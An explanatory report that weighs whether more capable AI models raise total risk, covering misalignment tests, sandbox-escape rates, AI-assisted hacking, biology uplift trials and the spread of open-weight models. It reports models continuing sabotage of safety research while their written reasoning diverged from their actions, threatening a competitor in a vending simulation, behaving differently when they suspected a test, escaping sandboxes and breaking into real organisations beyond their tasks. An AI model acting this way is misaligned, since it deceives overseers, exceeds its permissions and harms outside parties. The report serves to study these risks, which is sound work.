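Suppose a newer model fails half as often as an older one, but does three times as many tasks and causes twice as much harm per failure. Total expected harm triples, because ½ × 3 × 2 = 3. To keep it unchanged, the failure rate would have to fall sixfold, from 1% to about 0.17%. But the expected harm per task is the same for both models, so a customer who found the older model worth using would have no new reason to stop. An outsider who could be hurt by any of the failures would face three times the expected harm, unless the extra tasks replaced work in which people also made mistakes.

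Anthropic published failure rates for Mythos Preview but no comparable figures for how much autonomous work the model did or how much damage a typical failure caused. Its conclusion that risk had risen was therefore a judgement. That conclusion went against the company's commercial interest, which makes it more credible than a claim that risk had fallen would have been.

### Failures that tests miss

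Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing it for misalignment, which it had not done for earlier models. The tests did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which appeared later, in monitored internal use. The worst failures were rare and tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which are hard to simulate.

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 sessions. Testers who examine 1,000 sessions have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If staff then run a million sessions, they should expect about ten such failures. As models improve, failures become rarer and harder to find, but heavier use partly offsets the lower failure rate.

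Some outside tests also gave worse results than Anthropic's averages. In one, testers had models take over work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its output 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests that it was hiding what it did. No version started sabotage on its own, and real users may never give a model work that has already been partly sabotaged.

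Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had an early version compete against two older models at running simulated vending machines. The instructions were to maximise profit or be shut down. The early version turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices. Neither older model did anything similar. The instructions encouraged ruthlessness, but real businesses might give similar ones.

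Models may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. If such suspicion makes a model more careful, those tests understate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Incidents and risk ratings in 2026

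Newer models do not always behave better. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It ran the tests in a full simulation, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. Astra completed a software supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

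Astra's higher figure could reflect greater ability, greater willingness or both, because a model has to start an attack and finish it. If both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, for instance, Sol would have finished about 16% of its attempts and Astra 73%. Astra would then have behaved no worse than Sol but done 4.6 times as much damage, assuming equal harm per attack. Since the classifiers were off, the test does not show how often the released product would complete an attack.

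Real incidents had already happened by then. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to learn how a cybersecurity evaluation was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April.

These incidents changed how Anthropic rated its models. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had put the overall risk from Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic separately estimated how likely the model was to attempt something dangerous and how likely it was to succeed despite monitoring and security, since catastrophic harm would require both. It argued partly from earlier models, which it said could not have hidden hostile aims through so much use. Since no signs of such aims had appeared, it concluded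 that its training methods probably did not produce them. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases.

Anthropic kept using the phrase "very low" through July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model's alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the company had also assessed Fable 5 as very low. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised the assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

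Anthropic made the change because it had learned that its earlier confidence was too high. Some of the break-ins happened before the end of July, when it was rating the risk "very low". The change does not show that the September model was worse behaved than the one before it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without getting caught, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic says it could be wrong because models might be better at hiding or recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly with scale. A gain in general capability could make each of these more likely without any visible change in conduct.

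Verbal ratings can also obscure a trend, because "low" covers a range of probabilities and Anthropic does not publish the limits of that range. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 20%, the last would be about six times as risky as the model before the first. A reviewer who compared each release only with the previous one might never see an increase large enough to change the rating.

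### What changed by November

In October, Anthropic reported unintended model actions that it said were much less severe than those it had reported in July and September. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that got around restrictions on data, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

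The clearest improvement appeared in a test described in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5, released in June, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

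That is a more than twelvefold fall in five months, while the models became more capable. If the failure rate in ordinary use fell as much, the product of autonomous use and harm per failure would have to rise more than twelvefold to cancel the benefit. This is good evidence that training can quickly reduce a particular kind of misbehaviour once developers know about it, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour they have not thought to test for.

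Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Suspicion could more easily explain part of the fall in breakouts than all of it. If Mythos 5.2 were as inclined to break out as Mythos 5, suspicion would have to be stopping it about 92% of the time.

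Other measures improved less. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour was low but similar to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reported that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in one set of tests on agents, run without the usual extra safeguards. Yet Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios in the sandbox test, so a model can get better at staying within its own limits while getting worse at refusing harmful requests.

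Anthropic kept its rating at "low" for the November models. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with that rating but calls such assessments a matter of "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides without saying what result would have changed its mind. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that the new model's stronger covert capabilities weakened some of the arguments for the rating, but thought its conclusions still held because other arguments supported them. thezvi worries that by presenting each model as a small change from the last, Anthropic could keep relying on an argument after it stops being believable.

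### When people use up a safety gain

Anthropic's mountain guide is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to greater safety by taking more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had done this after the government required safer cars. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws had saved lives, and saw no significant sign that drivers compensated.

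Competition gives AI developers a stronger reason to compensate than most drivers have. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models rivals racing to build a powerful technology who can gain performance by giving up some safety. A rival might use a new safety method to reduce its risk, or keep the same risk and move faster.

In a hypothetical case, a company sets an AI agent's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, and each point adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a serious accident. The company is willing to accept a 1% chance, so it chooses level 5. Researchers then find a method that halves the risk each point adds. The chance of an accident falls to 0.5% if the company stays at level 5. But if it is still willing to accept 1%, it moves to level 10, and the research has led to more autonomy without reducing the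 chance of an accident.

Expected harm can even rise. An agent at level 10 has access to more systems, so an accident might be twice as bad. The chance of an accident is the same as before, so expected harm would double. A company that considered severity as well as probability would stop at about level 7, where expected harm returns to its original value.

Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview followed this pattern to some extent. Because the model was so reliable, staff often gave it broader permissions than earlier models and checked on it less frequently. But Anthropic also reduced exposure by withholding the model from the general public, mainly because of its cyber abilities, and by urging outside users not to deploy it where a reckless action could do lasting damage. Better behaviour need not lead to greater risk, because the effect depends on decisions like these.

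### Self-driving cars as a counterexample

With Waymo's self-driving cars, better performance does seem to have reduced harm. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared the cars' crash record up to January 2025 with that of human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

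Waymo's own researchers carried out the study, but outsiders can check much of the data because companies must report such crashes to American regulators. The study still covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over the distance studied.

With 85% fewer serious crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than six times as many miles as the human driving they replaced before the number of serious crashes returned to its old level. In practice, many of their trips replace ones that somebody would otherwise have driven. A better driving system also does not make a collision more destructive, because the car weighs the same and travels on the same roads.

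Unlike Waymo's cars, an improved AI agent may take on work that nobody did before, so its failures add to the total instead of replacing human ones. It may also get access to more important systems, where each failure does more harm. The comparison with Waymo is closest for an agent with a fixed job and fixed permissions, such as one that sorts invoices and cannot make payments. If a better model takes over that job and nothing else changes, fewer mistakes should mean less harm.

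## Whether more capable models lead to more misuse

A better model can help a person who wants to do damage, even if the model never misbehaves on its own. A high test score leads to harm only if the model improves what that person can achieve compared with, say, searching the internet, which researchers call *uplift*. The person must then use that advantage against a real victim and get past the victim's defences. The same general-purpose models can help with computer attacks and with biological weapons, but the evidence on uplift and harm looks very different in the two cases.

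### How good models are at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on self-contained hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Like METR, it tracks progress with time horizons, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months, which means almost a threefold increase each year. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means almost a sixfold increase each year. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

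The tasks are now almost too easy to measure these models' abilities. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process and produce on each task, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, although the estimate for the period before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

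The hacking skill came from general training in coding and reasoning. AISI calculates that models' time horizon on METR's ordinary software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. That is close to AISI's doubling time for hacking, as we would expect if both depend on the same ability.

A real break-in requires many steps in a row, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally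 capable versions could differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also became the first model to finish a second network, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulation leaves out much of what protects a real company. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. The simulation has no one watching for intruders and no defensive tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. Many real organisations have such networks, and an attacker who fails against one organisation can try another.

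### Harm from AI-assisted hacking

In hacking, uplift depends closely on the model's own skill, because the model can carry out most of the attack itself. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and that the model did 80–90% of the work. The hackers told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, exploiting a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor had described in 2024. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented login details that did not work.

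AI probably added more risk in the criminal's case than in the state group's. A government can hire skilled hackers, so the state group might have attacked many of the same targets without AI. The criminal's case is more worrying because attacks on that scale would normally take a team.

These cases show that people misuse models for hacking, but not whether the total harm has grown. The FBI recorded losses of more than $16 billion from online crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The research firm Chainalysis estimated that payments to ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand money) fell by 35% over the same period, from $1.25 billion to about $814 million. Models improved quickly that year, but neither figure is good evidence of their effect on crime. Investment fraud, which requires no hacking, was the largest part of the FBI's total, and ransom payments depend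 on police action and victims' willingness to pay as well as on the number of attacks. Both figures also predate Mythos Preview by more than a year, so they cannot show the effect of models that capable.

Counts of software flaws are also poor evidence of harm. Epoch AI found a spike in severe flaws that 21 major organisations disclosed, and attributes at least part of it to flaws becoming easier to find. But organisations usually disclose flaws to get them fixed, so the count can rise because defenders are doing better. The July break-in at Hugging Face did damage, but nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company, so it does not count as misuse.

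More informative measures would be how often investigators find that an AI agent carried out an attack and how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. Even then, a developer can see how customers use its own service but not how anyone uses a downloaded open-weight model. For now, the evidence that models have become better at hacking is much stronger than the evidence that they have increased the total damage it causes.

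### A head start for defenders

To let defenders benefit from Mythos Preview first, Anthropic gave the model to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive use under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the project later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In the earlier formula for a break-in, *a(1 − d)*, the restricted release is meant to hold down *a*, the attackers' chance of finding a flaw, while defenders use the time to raise *d*, their chance of repairing it first.

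Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. A gain in capability can help defenders a great deal, as it did with the browser Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, considered highly severe. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for a single version of the browser.

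Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the count in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

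| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled in this period, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three. These figures cover only flaws that reached a maintainer. Anthropic's models had flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, most of which nobody outside the company had checked.

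Finding a software flaw now takes little effort, but people still do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Anthropic says serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers, already overwhelmed by worthless AI-generated reports, asked it to slow down. Companies that repair their own code don't have to coordinate with outside volunteers, and customers of one Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

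A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. A better model makes that comparison faster, so publishing a patch can temporarily increase the danger to a hospital that takes months to install it.

The count of unpatched flaws probably overstates the danger in some ways. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request, and these may include false alarms. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Garrity (2026) examined the records about five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious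 and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary listed 421 patches, while its detailed ledger showed only 202.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a fantastic piece of publicity, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its data. If he is right about other models, the restricted release gave defenders less time than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could already use models that were just as good. He and Anthropic agree that maintainers had patched very few of the flaws by May.

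Glasswing therefore supports both sides of the argument about capability. Firefox became safer because a model got better at finding flaws. But *d* remains low for much of the open-source software that other programs depend on, and the head start will help less once attackers have similar models.

### How well models answer questions about viruses

Models have also made rapid progress on written tests of biology. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to diagnose and fix problems in laboratory experiments, which takes practical knowledge that textbooks often leave out. In April 2025, expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

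Models can pass on some of this knowledge to beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, giving them up to 13 hours to work on computer-based problems. Those with access to models beat experts on several tests. Overall, they were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

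But some of a model's knowledge doesn't reach the user. Hindustan Times reports that novices who used models scored 28% on the virology test, which was better than the experts but well below what o3 scored on its own. A beginner may not know which question to ask, or may reject a correct answer in favor of a wrong one. This loss matters less in hacking because an agent can act on its own answer.

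### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps people do physical laboratory work. In a randomised trial, 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and half could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

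The trial's core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Together these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with access to models completed all of them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

The people with models did better on some other measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through almost every stage of the work. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore have been a modest reduction in the success rate, no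 change, or more than a doubling.

The main result is even less precise, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. If models doubled the odds of success, we would expect about nine or ten people to finish with models and five without, and chance could easily hide a difference that small. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. The trial is reasonable evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

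The trial is even weaker evidence about newer models, depending on why people failed. Beginners lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching, such as keeping a sample sterile or seeing that cells are unhealthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a better chatbot might not do much to teach these skills. But the models also made mistakes, especially in choosing DNA sequences and chemicals. SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations and found that models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Developers are likely to fix many of these mistakes, so the trial is less informative about newer models to the extent that bad advice caused the failures.

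AISI's research gives more reason for concern. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI found models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI also reported that beginners could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. These were internal studies, so outsiders can check less of the work than they can for the published trial. The two results are compatible if models are much better at helping people write a plan than carry it out.

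The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they never had to join the tasks into a single project. But they were beginners with four hours of training in using AI. Someone with a biology degree could ask better questions and would recognise more of the wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

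Repeating the trial for each new model would be slow, because the laboratory work took eight weeks and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after it ended. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a smaller study of its model Beam, in which beginners only wrote plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the results were not statistically significant and that the company's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Models have improved for more than a year since Hong and colleagues collected their data.

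### What forecasters expect

Without direct evidence, policymakers have to rely partly on expert judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments would change their estimates. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median answers.

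| Situation the experts considered | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts expected greater capability to raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. In a different scenario, they expected safeguards to lower it from 1.25% to 0.4%. These safeguards would keep the best models' parameters private, make it harder to trick models into helping, and legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The experts thus expected a few measures to remove about 90% of the added risk. Nobody has tested whether real safeguards work that well.

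Most of the experts thought AI would not match the team of virologists until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio checked, o3 already had. The experts' forecasts would then put the annual risk at 1.5%, but there are good reasons not to take that figure literally. They considered a high test score slightly more dangerous than half of all non-experts being able to make influenza, which is odd because the second is much closer to an actual attack. The difference between the median guesses is also so small that it probably doesn't mean much.

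After o3's score was public, the institute ran a separate survey of 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that these forecasters put the risk of a major outbreak, defined somewhat more broadly, at 0.3%. The forecasters seem not to have taken o3's score as proof that the risk had risen fivefold.

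These forecasters expected 27% of people with models to complete the trial's core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median guess of 40%. After learning the result, those who answered the follow-up survey lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median estimate would be 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without. In their judgement, a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the disease.

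Even a small increase in the chance of an attack matters if the attack could kill millions of people. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers what would happen if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped substantially with planning an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, an increase the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. That implies an average of around two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed death toll.

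No known biological attack has depended on AI, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026. In October, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had independently started a weapons project or released a pathogen. This record is less reassuring than it seems, because several years without a major epidemic would hardly help distinguish an annual risk of 0.3% from one of 1.5%. The probability of a year without a major epidemic is 99.7% at the lower risk and 98.5% at the higher.

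### Why the same gain has different effects

An attack of either kind succeeds only if every step in a series works. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives the example of a seven-step project that succeeds less than 1% of the time because each step has only a 50% chance of working. How much a better model raises the chance of success depends on how many of the steps it can help with.

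| Invented seven-step attack | Chance that every step works |
|---|---|
| No help from AI (50% at each step) | 0.8% |
| AI raises three planning steps to 90% | 4.6% |
| AI raises all seven steps to 90% | 48% |

Hacking is closer to the bottom row, because every step happens on a computer. Biology is closer to the middle row, because a person has to handle living material in the later steps. Olvera concludes that the overall odds would remain extremely low even with AI's help. In this example they do remain extremely low, but they are also almost six times as high as before. A sixfold increase in the chance of an epidemic could matter more than a sixtyfold increase in the chance of someone stealing a company's files.

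Models help with more of the steps in hacking than in laboratory work, partly because feedback is faster. An agent that tries to exploit a flaw usually learns within seconds whether it worked, and can try again with little effort. In the laboratory trial, cells took days to grow, and participants could not tell from a dead culture which mistake had killed it. Fast feedback also makes it easier to train models to hack, since a developer can automatically reward each success.

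A biological attack also requires physical equipment and materials, and governments can restrict access to them. An attacker may have to order DNA from a company that screens its customers, and the US government introduced new rules for these orders in 2026. Software attacks have no comparable checkpoint, because anyone with a computer already has the necessary equipment.

Defence is slower in biology than in hacking, because vaccines take longer to arrive than software updates. A better model helps both attackers and defenders more in hacking, where its effect on total harm depends mostly on how quickly defenders act. In biology, better models have so far helped attackers less, but a mistake about how much they help would be far harder to correct.

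These differences are not permanent. Laboratories are starting to use robots that carry out experiments from written instructions, and some accept orders over the internet. If an attacker could send a model's plan to such a laboratory without anyone checking it, a lack of tacit skill would no longer be much of an obstacle, and the effect of general capability gains in biology would be closer to their effect in hacking.

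## Whether cheaper and more efficient AI spreads danger

Anthropic could give defenders a head start with Mythos Preview because few other companies could build a model like it. Falling costs shorten such head starts and can change the risk even if the best model becomes no more capable.

### How a capability spreads

Pilz and colleagues graph a model's performance against the money a developer invests in training compute. The curve rises because more money buys a better model. When chips or algorithms improve, the curve shifts. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given investment also buys more performance, so each developer can build a better model than before, which they call the *performance effect*.

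They then imagine three developers: a large company trying to build the best model in the world, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level, which none of them can afford at first. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches that level first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By then, the large company may have found a second, more dangerous capability that the others cannot yet reproduce.

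Suppose training a model with a certain capability costs $100 million today. If efficiency triples every year, the cost falls by a factor of 27 in three years, to about $3.7 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. If efficiency rises sixfold every year, the cost falls by a factor of 216 over the same period, to about $460,000, which is within reach of a small start-up.

The same reasoning gives the length of the head start. If the leader spends *L* dollars when it first reaches the capability, a follower can spend *S*, and a dollar of training goes *g* times as far each year, the follower catches up after

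*T = ln(L / S) / ln(g)*

years. With a leader who spends $100 million, the formula gives these intervals:

| Follower's budget | Efficiency triples yearly | Rises sixfold yearly | Rises twentyfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 9 months |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |

Pilz and colleagues see this interval as time to prepare defences. The leader can warn governments, and defenders can use its model to find weaknesses before anyone else has a comparable one. A leader that increases its spending lengthens the interval, because it reaches each capability earlier, while it is still expensive. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4 three years later.

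But defenders benefit from the interval only once the developer has noticed the capability and told them. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, in which case attackers and defenders would learn of them at the same time.

### How fast training is getting cheaper

The length of the head start depends heavily on *g*, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ enormously. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares its results with a standard estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Their estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of making a language model. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is a factor of about six each year.

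The MIRI researcher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later stages of training. For each level of capability, he took the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute was falling. The median line showed a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted toward the capability levels he trusted most showed about 60-fold. After considering other research, he expected progress of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold. Within that range, a capability that cost $100 million at the start of the year would cost between $500,000 and $50 million at the end.

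His estimate concerns *catch-up* progress, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match what others have already done. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a new model on an older model's answers. Recent models' training data may also have included the test questions, and many models use more computation when they answer, which can make up for less training. Copying is a legitimate part of the access effect because a follower who copies an ability really does have it, unlike one who has only memorised a test.

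A company can sometimes catch up with a leading AI model using much less training compute. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an updated version of its R1 model, which had almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about an eighth as much training compute. Algorithms across the whole field cannot have improved eightfold in three months, so much of the difference must come from how the two companies worked. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that a follower needs nearly as much compute as the leader.

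### Why the real head start is shorter

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that each developer can use only the AI models it trains itself, but people with almost no money can download models that richer companies have published. Under the basic model's formula, someone with $10,000 would need at least three years to catch up, whereas open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within months.

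Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its estimates of this lag since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, makes a separate comparison for cybersecurity. Mozilla made another comparison by fitting trends to METR's time horizons, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

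| Source of the estimate | Date | Ability compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, internal tests | January–September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
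| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The lag is well under a year by every estimate, but the estimates don't establish whether it is shrinking. AISI's figures fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly. Epoch AI's cyber index uses different tests from AISI's, so its October figure does not mean that the gap widened after July. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about 11 months. That extrapolation is doubtful, because open developers can progress more easily while they have someone to copy.

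A published model can be too large for most people to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3, published by Moonshot, another Chinese company, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top on one widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can rent a large model from a hosting company, but the company could monitor him or cut him off. An attacker who wants complete privacy has to wait for an equally capable model that he can run himself, though the wait may not be long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier.

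In cybersecurity, a lag of four to seven months leaves little time to fix software flaws. More than six months into Project Glasswing, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch. Attackers can exploit the delay without the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

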